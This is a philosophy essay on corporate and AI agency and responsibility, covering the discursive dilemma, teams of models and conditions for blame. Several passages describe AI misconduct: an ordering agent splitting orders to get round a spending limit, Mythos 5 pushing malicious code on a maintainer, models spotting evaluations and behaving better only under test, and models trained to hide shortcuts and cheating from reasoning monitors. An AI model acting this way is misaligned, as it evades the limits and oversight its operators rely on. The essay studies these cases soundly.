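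Fenoglio (2026) objects in *Asymmetric Communication* that making a commitment requires a position in a social practice where others can challenge what one says and impose sanctions, and that no amount of capability can show that a model has such a position. A company arguably has one, since customers can hold it to its contracts and courts can fine it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems one. His argument is about commitments, though, and beliefs seem to require less, since a castaway with nobody to answer to can still believe there is water on the island.

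### Predicting one agent in two ways

Suppose the retailer's stock-ordering agent finds that its usual coffee supplier has run out. Its memory file records that a cheap alternative has twice delivered late and that a more expensive one always delivers on time. Refilling the shelf would cost $6,000, but the agent needs approval for any order over $5,000.

An observer who takes the intentional stance will say that the agent wants full shelves, prefers reliable suppliers and believes that the cheap supplier is unreliable. She can then predict that it will order from the expensive one without knowing whether that supplier takes orders by email or through a website, since the agent will use whichever works. But she can't tell from the goals in its instructions what it will do about the spending limit. It might ask the manager or place two orders of $3,000.

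A second observer ignores the model's goals and predicts its behavior from how the developer trained it. He can say little about which supplier it will choose, because nobody can work that out from billions of sentences of training text. He can say more about how it will handle the spending limit. If the training rewarded finished tasks and rarely penalized workarounds, the model is more likely to place two smaller orders to get around the limit. He can also foresee some errors. If the supplier's product code is missing, the model may invent a plausible one, because it learned to produce plausible text.

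An agent's behavior is easier to predict from its ascribed goals when the task is familiar and there are many routes to the same result, and from its training when its instructions leave a conflict unresolved or it is likely to malfunction. Similarly, Dennett expects that an alarm clock's design can't be used to predict what the clock will do when it is full of liquid helium.

The first observer can learn from the second by supposing that the agent cares more about finishing its task than about respecting limits. If this also predicts how the agent will treat limits on working hours or file access, she has found a better interpretation. If she has to invent a new desire to explain each new error, the intentional stance is no longer useful. Accurate predictions in routine weeks are also weak evidence of how the agent will behave in an emergency, unless she knows something about why those predictions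 succeed. A goal that came from training can still be a real goal, just as people really want food even though that desire came from evolution.

### Thermostats and simple robots

Critics object that interpretivism attributes beliefs to far too many things. Dennett accepts that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, and he sees no sharp line between thermostats and people. But he also thinks the thermostat's beliefs have almost no content. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. If engineers enabled it to see shivering people, infer from the date and place that the weather must be cold, and buy fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would be more definitely about the room's temperature.

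Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition, that ascribing a goal must unify behavior that a description of the underlying mechanism would not. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. The goal of getting food unifies this behavior, while a description of the animal's physiology is unlikely to reveal what it has in common. A thermostat has one simple mechanism, so ascribing a goal to it unifies nothing. The older stock program fails for the same reason, since it has a single reordering rule. The language-model agent has a good claim to meet the condition, since searching for a supplier, writing an email and choosing a substitute product have little in common except that they help to fill the shelves.

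Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these, but a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust has several. They see little reason to deny that the vacuum cleaner is an agent to some degree, as long as we remember how limited it is. Counting it as an agent creates no problem for assessing responsibility, because an agent must meet much stronger conditions before anyone can reasonably blame it.

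### One model, many characters

A language model can write as a cautious accountant in one conversation and as a reckless gambler in the next. An actor who plays both parts still has his own opinions about money, and friends can learn them by talking to him offstage. It is less clear that a model has opinions of its own apart from the roles it plays. Its factual knowledge may be fairly stable, since it draws on much of the same information in either role, but the two characters have different goals.

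Interpretivism allows that some questions about what an entity believes have no answer. Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, and that two rival interpretations of someone can be equally good. The same could be true of a model that has no assigned role. A model in a language-model agent is easier to interpret, because its instructions and memory may keep it in one role for months. The ordering agent could have a stable preference for reliable suppliers even if the underlying model has no preferences about suppliers.

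Companies can also seem inconsistent. A sales department may call a product safe while the legal department warns of its dangers, but the company's decision rules can determine which statement is its official position. A system prompt is less dependable, since a cleverly worded message from a supplier might draw the model into a different role. An assessor can test for this by rewording the agent's instructions, having strangers make unusual requests, and making its apparent goal harder to pursue. If the agent still prefers reliable suppliers under all these conditions, there is a good case for saying that the preference belongs to the agent. If a change of tone is enough to remove the preference, the assessor has probably been interpreting a character the model was playing.

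## Checking that the agency is the entity's own

A company or an AI system might have beliefs and goals and still only carry out what other people want. A company's decisions come from its members, and an AI system's goals come from the people who built it and gave it its task. If those people's attitudes explain everything the entity does, a skeptic can say they are the only agents involved. List and Pettit's reply for groups begins with a problem about voting.

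### Three workers and a safety guard

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine an employee-owned company whose workers have to decide whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree to forgo it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and each of them could bear the loss. After discussion, the three workers are inclined to vote as follows.

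| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard be effective? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the workers is inconsistent. Worker 1, for instance, votes against the sacrifice because he thinks the guard would not work. But if the company follows the majority on every question, it will accept all three reasons for buying the guard and still refuse to buy it.

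List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma, because the company cannot both follow its members on every question and hold a rational set of views. If it votes only on the pay rise, the workers keep the money, but the company has no collective view about the reasons. If it votes on the three reasons and lets the results decide, the workers lose the pay rise although all three think they should keep it, and the company holds a view that none of its members holds.

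Groups often can't avoid the problem by voting only on conclusions. A promotions committee may have to judge whether a candidate is qualified and experienced as well as whether to promote her. The problem can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defense spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, with its earlier decisions on record. Different majorities may have supported those decisions, so a third majority vote could leave the party with an inconsistent program. According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit's key claim is that certain kinds of groups come under overwhelming pressure to put the rationality of their collective judgments first.

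### The impossibility theorem

The difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit consider any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two independent claims, and also whether both claims are true. They assume that each person's own judgments are rational. They then prove that no procedure for turning the members' judgments into the group's can satisfy all of these conditions:

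- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and depends on them in the same way for every claim.
- **Completeness:** for every claim under consideration, the group accepts either the claim or its negation.
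- **Consistency:** the group never accepts both a claim and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** if the judgments the group accepts entail another claim under consideration, the group accepts that claim too.

A court case that List and Pettit take from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager shows why. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The first judge accepts only that there was a valid contract, the second accepts only that there was a breach, and the third accepts both. So two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there were not both. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the court may consider only how many judges accept a claim, so it must treat these three claims alike. The court contradicts itself if it accepts all three. It also contradicts itself if it accepts none, because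 completeness then forces it to hold that there was no valid contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both.

The same argument works for larger odd-numbered courts if we add judges in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who accepts neither. An even-numbered court can fail more simply, when half the judges accept a claim and half deny it. The claim and its negation then have equal support, so the court must accept both or neither.

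Many groups hold consistent views, so they must be giving up at least one of the conditions. A group can give up universal domain by discussing matters until its members could stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. An odd-numbered group can then safely use majority voting, because its views will be those of the person in the middle. A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or systematicity by voting only on the premises. It can also give up completeness by taking a position only when support is very wide, but List and Pettit think this would often leave it unable to act.

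Whether the group has views of its own depends on which of these solutions it uses. If one person decides everything, the group's views are that person's. The workers' company gets a view that belongs to no member only because it reasons from its premises. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every organized group has such views, so an assessor still has to find out how a particular company decides.

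Later work, such as *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009), varies the conditions. Those it discusses include preserving unanimous judgments and not letting one member dictate the result. The workers' company violates the first when it reasons from its premises, because it overrides all three workers' votes. The company is therefore a clear example of a group view that differs from its members' views, but real workers would have good reason to resist its procedure.

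### Why the company's view is not just the workers' view

The company's view still depends entirely on its workers. Once they have chosen the procedure, their votes on the three reasons determine the result. Philosophers describe this by saying that the group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes. This dependence alone does not show that the group's attitudes are just the members' attitudes.

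A second company shows why this doesn't follow. It uses the same procedure, but its three workers all think that the guard would be effective, the loss bearable and the danger slight. The workers in both companies all want to keep the pay rise, yet the first company gives it up and the second keeps it. Someone who knew only what the workers thought about the pay rise could not predict either company's decision. They would also need to know what the workers thought about the other questions and how the company combines the answers. List calls this kind of dependence holistic.

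The example rules out the simplest reduction, on which "the company thinks we should give up the rise" means that most of its workers think so, but it does not rule out a more complicated one. With three workers and a known rule, anyone can work out the company's view from the votes and replace any statement about that view with a longer one about the votes and the rule. For a firm with thousands of employees and decades of past decisions, the longer statement might be too complicated for anyone to use. Whether it would still count as a reduction depends partly on what "reduction" means.

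*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a sharper objection, that a group's belief may depend on its members having some weaker attitude toward the same claim. All three workers believe they should keep the pay rise, but after the vote each may go along with giving it up as the company's position. The company's view could then consist in their going along with it, so a simple reduction might be possible after all. This is a good objection to inferring irreducibility directly from the theorem. Even so, no worker's own judgment about what to do explains what the company did, and that matters more for blame.

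People can also be blamed for going along with a decision. If all the workers can see that the company is about to do something none of them wants, they can reopen the question, and anyone who stays silent may share the blame. A company is more likely to do what nobody in it would choose, without anybody being at fault, if no one sees the whole decision. For example, engineers might decide that a part is strong enough, lawyers that the warning label is adequate, and accountants that a recall would cost too much, while the company's rules combine the three answers.

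### List's reply about AI systems

List concedes that he has no such theorem for AI, since a single language-model agent has no members whose judgments it could fail to match. But he denies that this weakens the case for treating its agency as its own, because the theorem answers a worry that arises only for groups. Since a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members, we might suspect that they are nothing more than the members' attitudes. An AI system's attitudes do not supervene on any human being's attitudes. Designers and operators cause the system's attitudes, but they are not parts of the system in the way that members are parts of a group.

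List compares designers to parents, who do much to shape a child but are not normally responsible for what she does as an adult. He is right that people's attitudes don't determine an AI system's attitudes the way votes determine a company's. Developers who train a model twice with the same aims and data can get two models that behave differently, because training involves chance. The workers' company can reach a different result only if a vote or the rule changes.

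Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) make the same point with an example in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* A racist programmer builds a system that approves mortgages in a racist pattern. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the system carries on as before. Bhargava and Velasquez think a racist group would change if all its members reformed, because the members would begin to remove its racist policies. This could take years if the bias lay in a lending formula that nobody had examined, but the members would still be the ones using it.

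Such independence from the maker is not enough for agency, though, since a landmine also remains dangerous after the soldier who laid it has changed his mind. List's reply therefore presupposes that the AI system has beliefs and goals of its own. It is also not enough that the people involved are only causes, because the hidden operator of List's shop robot is only a cause too. List excludes remotely piloted systems and applies his claim to those above a certain threshold of autonomy.

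Whether a choice is the agent's own depends on who settled the question at hand. If the manager told the retailer's ordering agent to buy coffee from the expensive supplier, she made the choice. If she told it only to keep the shelves full and it chose the supplier by comparing delivery records, the choice was at least partly its own, even though she gave it the goal. An employee who works out how to achieve a goal set by her boss is also making choices of her own. The comparison with parents is less helpful, because parents cannot rewrite an adult child's goals overnight, whereas the retailer can rewrite its agent's. Whether such manipulation would excuse the agent depends on whether it still responds to reasons.

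### Bhargava and Velasquez's dilemma

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that corporate responsibility is the wrong model for AI, and that the usual moral reasons for blaming corporations don't carry over to AI either. They grant, for the sake of argument, that corporations have beliefs, intentions and even feelings, but they object that a corporation can act only through its members. They argue that when a corporation seems to have done something wrong, we can't justifiably blame the corporation, whether or not any of the members who brought about the wrong are morally responsible for it.

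Bhargava and Velasquez argue that if the members are responsible, the corporation had no choice, because its beliefs, desires and intentions came from its members and it had no way to reject them. They compare the corporation to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he cannot help doing something wrong. We would excuse him, and they think we should nearly always excuse the corporation for the same reason.

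The comparison with the neuroscientist doesn't fit most companies. He is a separate person who overrides his victim's own way of making decisions, whereas a vote of the directors at a proper meeting is how a company makes its decisions. The comparison works better for a company whose owner forges the minutes and ignores the board. It also works for a front company, where it seems right to blame the outsider who controls it rather than the company.

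A company can also influence its members. Suppose a firm has for years promoted managers who skip maintenance, and a new manager learns to skip it too. She is responsible for what she does, but it would be odd to say she forced the company to skip maintenance. One agent's responsibility need not exclude another's. For example, someone who pays for a murder and the killer who carries it out are both guilty.

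Bhargava and Velasquez can reply that the payer and the killer have separate intentions, while a corporation's intention is just its members' intention. But the discursive dilemma calls the claim about corporations into question, since none of the three workers intended to give up the pay rise. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan, 2023) raises another difficulty. Historicism is the view that a responsible agent must have the right kind of past, for example one without manipulation. Collins and de Haan describe four morally responsible organized groups that existing versions of this view have trouble with. If they are right about these groups, we can't safely excuse a group just because other agents shaped its intentions.

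### When no member is to blame

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that if instead none of the members is responsible, that does not show that the corporation did anything. Every visitor to a museum is capable of spraying "ugly" on a Mondrian, but if someone does it, that capability is no reason to blame any particular visitor. Wanting the result is not enough either, since a man who plans to rob a store and finds it already robbed has not robbed it.

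In another case, a mafia don at a wedding is planning to kill a rival. His toddler, who thinks he is holding a toy gun, shoots the rival dead. The toddler is not morally responsible, and the don did not murder the rival, even though he wanted him dead. By the same reasoning, a corporation is not to blame for a harm just because it wanted the harm and its members caused it. Its intention must also have brought about their act in the right way.

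This is a fair demand, and defenders of corporate responsibility can often meet it. If a board decides to keep using a cheap valve and a worker fits it because of the resulting instruction, we can ask whether he would have fitted it had the board decided otherwise. The toddler, by contrast, would have fired whatever the don had decided. At Zeebrugge, the best evidence against the ferry company is that managers ashore had turned down the captains' requests for indicator lights, not that the individuals' shares of the blame were too small. Those refusals link the company's way of making decisions to the captain's ignorance of the open doors.

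Bhargava and Velasquez object to appealing to orders, saying it makes no sense to describe a corporation as ordering its members to carry out a decision they helped make. But the worker who fits the valve usually had no vote. Even a person who did vote can be bound by a result she opposed, as a legislator has to obey a law she voted against.

They also argue that existing theories leave no room for corporate excuses. Suppose a foreign government planted a mole in the oil company BP and the mole caused a spill. BP would not be to blame, they say, but existing theories can't explain why. The explanation seems to be that the mole's act did not come from any BP decision or policy, though BP might be at fault for hiring him carelessly.

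Bhargava and Velasquez accept that a group has an excuse if it votes to do something wrong because kidnappers are threatening to kill one of its members. They find this case too easy, since the members' own intentions may account for the group's. They ask for a case in which a group has an excuse but its members' intentions do not fully account for what it did. They say no such example comes easily to mind.

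The voting table can supply one. Suppose a retailer has received complaints about a heater. Its safety committee will keep selling the heater only if the fault is rare, the repair works and the warning label is clear. The three members vote in the same pattern as the workers, so the retailer keeps selling the heater although each member would have withdrawn it. A house burns down. Two members had believed the repair worked only because a laboratory forged its test results, and nobody could have detected the forgery. The retailer has an excuse, because it was deceived, and no member had the intention on which it acted.

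The dilemma is therefore an objection to blaming a corporation by elimination when no individual is to blame for a harm, but not to blaming it when there is evidence of how its decision led to the harm.

### Teams of models

Bhargava and Velasquez think AI agents avoid the dilemma because they neither consist of other agents nor act through them. If so, it would be easier to argue for AI responsibility directly than by way of corporations.

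A single language-model agent still reasonably fits this description, since its instructions, permissions and memory file are not agents. It may use other agents, as Mythos 5 did when it tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but they do not become part of it, just as a plumber does not become part of the woman who hires him. A corporation depends on its members more deeply, because it can do nothing without them.

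The description does not fit AI agents that work in teams. Suppose the retailer replaces its safety committee with three models, each with access to different records, and gives them the same rule about the heater.

| | Is the fault rare? | Does the repair work? | Is the warning clear? | Keep selling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
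| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Software counts the votes on the first three questions and applies the rule. The heater stays on sale, although every model would have withdrawn it. List and Pettit's theorem applies to this team as well as to the workers, because it is about procedures for combining judgments and doesn't require the judges to be human. List's concession is therefore true of single AI systems but not of teams that combine their members' verdicts. The theorem helps to show that the team's decision can differ from what its models concluded, but it doesn't show that the decision is independent of the people who chose the rule.

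The workers find out what their company has decided and can reopen the question. But if the team's three models answer once and stop, none of them learns the result, and the team cannot notice that it is acting against the advice of all its members. It would do little more than count votes. The team would have a better claim to a view of its own if it kept a record of earlier decisions, checked new ones against them and revised whichever seemed mistaken, as List and Pettit's political party has to do in September.

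An assessor should also check whether the models' judgments really differ. Three copies of one model with the same records would probably agree most of the time, and any disagreement might be due to chance. A disagreement is more informative when the models have different records or come from different developers.

Other ways of organizing the team would give different results. If a lead model reads the others' reports and makes the decision, the team has given up anonymity, and its view is the lead model's. The retailer could also require very wide agreement. List and Pettit report a theorem that a group voting on four questions will never contradict itself if it accepts a claim only when more than three-quarters of its members do. With three models, all of them must agree. The team would withdraw the heater, since all three models reject keeping it on sale, but it would have no view on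 any of the three reasons.

Bhargava and Velasquez's dilemma can apply to AI systems that work in teams of this kind. Its first half will seldom apply, because a model that is not a moral agent cannot be morally responsible for what the team does. On the second half, a team may do better than many companies, since the software's log could show exactly how the votes kept the heater on sale. But the safety committee had members who could understand why it is wrong to sell a dangerous heater. If none of the models can understand this, it is hard to see how the team could.

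### Companies with both human and AI members

Most companies that use AI agents will have human members too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford announced a workshop on whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how this might affect the group's responsibility. Storrs-Fox, one of the organizers, gives an answer in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, and expects companies such as Boeing to give AI agents many of the jobs that engineers, managers and quality inspectors do now.

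Like List and Pettit, Storrs-Fox assumes that only an agent with some understanding of morality can deserve blame. Boeing can have this understanding through its employees, who can recognise that cutting corners was wrong and respond by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. It would not lose this understanding just by adding AI members. But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent deserves blame for a particular act only if it could have applied its moral understanding to that act. He thinks current AI systems have no such understanding, so he concludes that a group of humans and AI systems can meet this condition only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

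Storrs-Fox argues that blaming the human members as a group, and leaving the AI members out, may not work because the humans may not form a group agent on their own. The left-handed employees of a company have no goals or decisions of their own as a group, and they would not acquire any if AI agents replaced all their right-handed colleagues. This argument is persuasive when humans and AI agents work side by side throughout a company, but less so when the humans are the board, because a board already has its own meetings and decisions.

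How much a human has to do is harder to say, and Storrs-Fox does not yet specify which roles humans would have to fill. Suppose that a manager at the retailer has to approve each of the three models' decisions. If she has an hour to read the complaints about the heater but approves the decision without reading them, the retailer could have applied her moral judgment to the decision and did not. That looks like negligence, and the retailer has no excuse. If she receives 400 decisions a day, her approval is a formality, and under Storrs-Fox's condition the retailer may not be to blame for selling this particular heater. It could still be to blame for arranging its decisions so that nobody could examine them, since human directors made that choice.

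Storrs-Fox also thinks that mixed groups can help to close responsibility gaps. If an AI agent acts as a member of a company, its act is the company's act, and the company can answer for it even if the AI agent cannot. He therefore suggests that we will often have reason to stop AI agents, as far as possible, from acting outside mixed groups. But by his own condition, if no human plays an appropriate role in what the AI member does, the company is not to blame for it either, and the gap remains. His proposal would therefore close gaps only if companies gave people real influence over their AI members' decisions, which would also lose some of the savings from using AI. The need for human influence depends on his assumption that AI systems cannot themselves grasp moral matters. We can use List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility to test that assumption.

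## Applying List and Pettit's three conditions to language-model agents

List argues that when a company or an AI system does harm and no person seems fully to blame, it does not follow that the company or system is to blame. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which neither it nor any person is to blame. An entity that does harm is to blame only if it has certain capacities, which List and Pettit set out in three conditions.

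### Two versions of the conditions

Pettit's "Responsibility Incorporated" gives the conditions in this form:

- **Value relevance:** the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- **Value judgment:** the agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
- **Value sensitivity:** the agent has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgment.

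List's 2021 version is different:

- **Moral agency:** the agent can judge its choices right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge:** the agent has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** the agent has the control it needs to choose between its options.

Pettit starts from the choice, whereas List starts from the agent. List drops the separate condition about the importance of the choice and splits Pettit's second condition in two, putting understanding under moral agency and evidence under knowledge. He also moves the ability to act on a moral judgment into the first condition, which fixes a weakness in List and Pettit's 2011 book. The book's wording, quoted in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy, 2023), requires only control over the options, so an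 agent could meet it without being able to do anything because it was right. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), an intermediate version, calls the third condition "free choice" and explains that we should not fully blame someone who had no alternatives or no causal control over what they did.

List's version suits a regulator who has to decide whether to license a system before it has faced any particular choice. It also separates knowledge of ethics from knowledge of the situation, and an AI system can easily have a great deal of the first and very little of the second.

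### Why Pettit thinks the conditions are enough

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit compares the three conditions to the traditional catechism's requirements of grave matter, full knowledge and full consent. He sees no need for a further condition because he thinks an agent can escape blame in only two ways. It may be exempt because it lacks the general capacity to make moral judgments and act on them, or it may be excused because something kept it from using that capacity on this occasion, such as a threat, a broken leg or unavoidable ignorance.

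Pettit then considers whether someone can be blamed for a chance lapse. Suppose an engineer can recognize good reasons to report a fault and reliably acts on such reasons, but this time fails to. If her capacity is just a reliable disposition, the failure must come from some chance misfiring in her brain, which seems a strange thing to blame her for. Pettit replies that we hold people responsible partly to regulate what they do. Ignorance and threats count as excuses because demanding better behavior would have been unlikely to work. A misfiring doesn't count as one, because people are less likely to lapse when they know that others expect them to take care. If every lapse of this kind were an excuse, nobody could ever be to blame.

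This reply works less well for a language-model agent. A company that loses customers over a lapse can change its procedures. Rebuking a model usually changes only the text it is working from, and perhaps its memory file, unless the developer trains it again. An agent could therefore have the three capacities and still be largely unaffected by being held responsible, which for Pettit is the practice that makes those capacities matter. Other philosophers think the conditions are insufficient for a different reason, because a responsible agent must also have feelings such as guilt.

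### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

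Piovarchy uses the case to show how easily a company can meet the conditions. The choice was morally significant because the extra pollution harmed other people. Volkswagen understood that harm and the law. It also had control, since nobody forced it to cheat. When it pleaded guilty, it accepted that supervisors had realized they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the American limits and sell well. But it could still have been honest and sold fewer diesels in America.

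The second condition is the most open to dispute, because it requires Volkswagen itself to have understood what it was doing. If two junior programmers had hidden the software from everyone else, the company would have been their victim, much as BP would be the victim of the imagined mole. But the people involved included supervisors, and a carmaker has staff who check emissions and certify them to regulators. The company had at least reasonable access to the truth, which is all List's knowledge condition requires.

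### An agent that can take food off the shelves

Suppose the retailer now lets its stock-ordering agent withdraw products from sale in every store. One night a supplier emails that a batch of baby formula may be contaminated and that test results will take two days. There is no other formula in stock. The agent's instructions tell it to keep the shelves full and don't mention safety.

This choice is morally significant, and the agent faces it because of its permissions, not its intelligence. If the agent could only draft orders for a manager to send, the manager would make the decision about the formula. Babies' health would also depend on what a very simple program did if it had the same permissions, so the first condition excludes few systems that have real power.

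List explains that the other conditions matter for such systems because engineers cannot anticipate every situation, so the systems must be able to assess new ones themselves. A self-driving car, for example, may have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into a parked car's mirror. Similarly, the retailer did not foresee the email about the formula.

### Testing its moral judgment

List describes two ways to give a machine moral judgment. Engineers can program explicit constraints, which are easier to check in advance but very hard to write well. Alternatively, they can train the machine on many examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgment but makes it harder to verify. Language-model agents combine the two, since the operator writes a few rules and training has to supply the rest. The stock-ordering agent may well conclude, without being told, that the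 babies' safety matters more than full shelves.

One sensible verdict is weak evidence of judgment, because the training text contains many sensible verdicts. Checking whether the verdict stays the same after changes that should make no moral difference is more informative. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would have done more good overall.

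A second experiment tested how the wording of a question affected the answers. Most of the models were biased toward answering "no", so their advice could change when the experimenters reversed the question. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to withdraw the formula and when asked whether to leave it on sale. The human participants did not have this bias. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots and concluded that this training was the likely source of the bias.

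Social pressure can also change a model's verdict. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presented 11 models with moral conflicts, each described once from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

These experiments tested models giving advice, not agents using tools, and the models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for a current agent. The retailer could still use the same methods, by phrasing the question about the formula both ways or having a pretend supplier insist that the batch is fine without offering evidence. If the verdict changes, something other than the risk to babies is influencing it.

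Consistency is not enough, since a program that never withdraws anything is perfectly consistent. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes ten criteria for language models in morally important roles. One of them, context sensitivity, requires the verdict to change when the morally relevant facts do. If the supplier's email were about a misprinted label on paper towels, the agent should probably leave them on sale. Another criterion requires the model to acknowledge reasonable moral disagreement and the limits of its own knowledge. But Brophy assumes that these models are not moral agents and asks only whether they behave reliably enough to do the job. Meeting the criteria would therefore be a reason to trust the agent with decisions about formula, but much less of a reason to blame it for a wrong one.

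An agent's statement that it is unable to make moral judgments would not settle whether it can. Pettit argues that a company cannot excuse itself this way, because to say that it can't tell whether selling toxic food is wrong, it would need the concept of wrongness, and so would already have the ability it denies. But having a concept doesn't guarantee being able to apply it. A tourist can know what rudeness is and still be unable to tell which local gestures are rude. Pettit's argument also assumes that the speaker understands the words, and whether a language model does is part of what is in question.

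### What it can find out about its situation

The agent knows about the contamination only because of the email. It can search for news of the supplier and write back with questions, but it can't smell the formula or visit the factory. Under List's knowledge condition, an agent is excused if it can't get the information it needs through no fault of its own. A language-model agent may often be in this position, because other people decide which messages and records it sees. If the retailer had blocked emails about safety, the agent would have this excuse, but the retailer would not.

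An agent also needs to know whether its choice is real. Developers and safety institutes constantly test models in invented situations, so a model may reasonably suspect that the babies don't exist. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. If shown one from a test and one from ordinary use, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models could therefore often recognize a test, but they could also mistake a real situation for one.

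That mistake can be an excuse. An actor who fires a gun that he reasonably believes is a prop may not be to blame for shooting someone. The mistake would be a weaker excuse if the agent could easily have checked, or if it knew that a wrong guess could poison a child. Even a small chance that the formula is real seems a good enough reason to withdraw it.

The ability to recognize tests also makes every other condition harder to assess. Volkswagen's cars passed official tests because their software detected the tests and lowered emissions during them. A model that recognizes tests could likewise make good choices during them but bad ones in ordinary use. Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, and assessing an AI agent similarly requires records of its ordinary work.

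### Control over what it does

The agent has some control, since it can withdraw the formula or leave it in place. Whether its moral judgment determines that choice depends on how it responds when the reasons change.

Pettit considers a company that admits it can make moral judgments but says it can't get its staff to act on them. He answers that a company can usually set up inspections and discipline. He argues that if it can give itself the capacity to do better, it already has that capacity. It may need time to set these up, which might excuse a first or second failure but not a long run of them.

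A language-model agent has much less power to improve itself than a company does. It can write "check safety notices first" in its memory file or ask the manager for clearer instructions, but it normally can't retrain the model or change its own permissions. The retailer and the developer hold most of the power that Pettit attributes to the company. So if the agent repeatedly fails to act on its judgment, the failures will often be evidence against the people who could have changed it.

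### Conversability

Pettit thinks an agent fit to be held responsible is conversable, meaning that others can challenge it with reasons and it can answer with reasons. This takes more than the ability to talk, and Pettit distinguishes reporting an attitude from avowing it.

Suppose a journalist writes that the retailer intends to recall the formula, and no recall follows. The journalist can say that she misjudged the retailer's intentions. An authorized spokesperson who announced the recall can't say this, because her announcement formed the retailer's intention and left nothing for her to misjudge. She can still say that the retailer changed its mind, perhaps because new tests cleared the batch. If she had promised a recall, she couldn't use that excuse either.

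A person or a company that gives up excuses in this way runs a greater risk when it speaks, which makes its word more credible. The law holds companies to such statements. If the proper officers sign a loan, the company must repay it, even if unhappy shareholders claim that the officers mistook what the company intended. Members accept this because nobody would otherwise do business with the company. List adds that many organizations have compliance departments and ethics committees that let them consider moral objections and act on them.

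Language models can give reasons. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that before these models existed, anything that could reason in words could also answer for what it did, so nobody had to ask whether something could have one ability without the other. Pettit's account helps explain what language models might lack, which is a connection between what they say and what they do.

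The agent is conversable only if the reasons it gives are the ones it acts on. Suppose it leaves the formula on sale and explains that the risk is tiny, and the manager shows it that the risk is considerable. If the agent decided based on its view of the risk, her argument should change what it does. But if it decided because it was instructed to keep the shelves full, it may agree with everything she says and do the same again next week, with a new explanation.

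### When stated reasons and actual reasons separate

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which appears to let an assessor check whether their actions match their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that made this check less reliable. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it was taking fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

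The penalty had trained the model to write less about its shortcuts, so an assessor who read only its reasoning would have thought its conduct much better than it was. Google's figures come from a single accidental run, which Google cites to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had already produced a similar effect on purpose, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide those plans and went on cheating. An assessor who does not work for the developer would find it hard to know whether such a penalty had affected a given model. How well a model's reasons match its conduct depends on how the developer trained it, so an assessor has to check this separately for each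 model.

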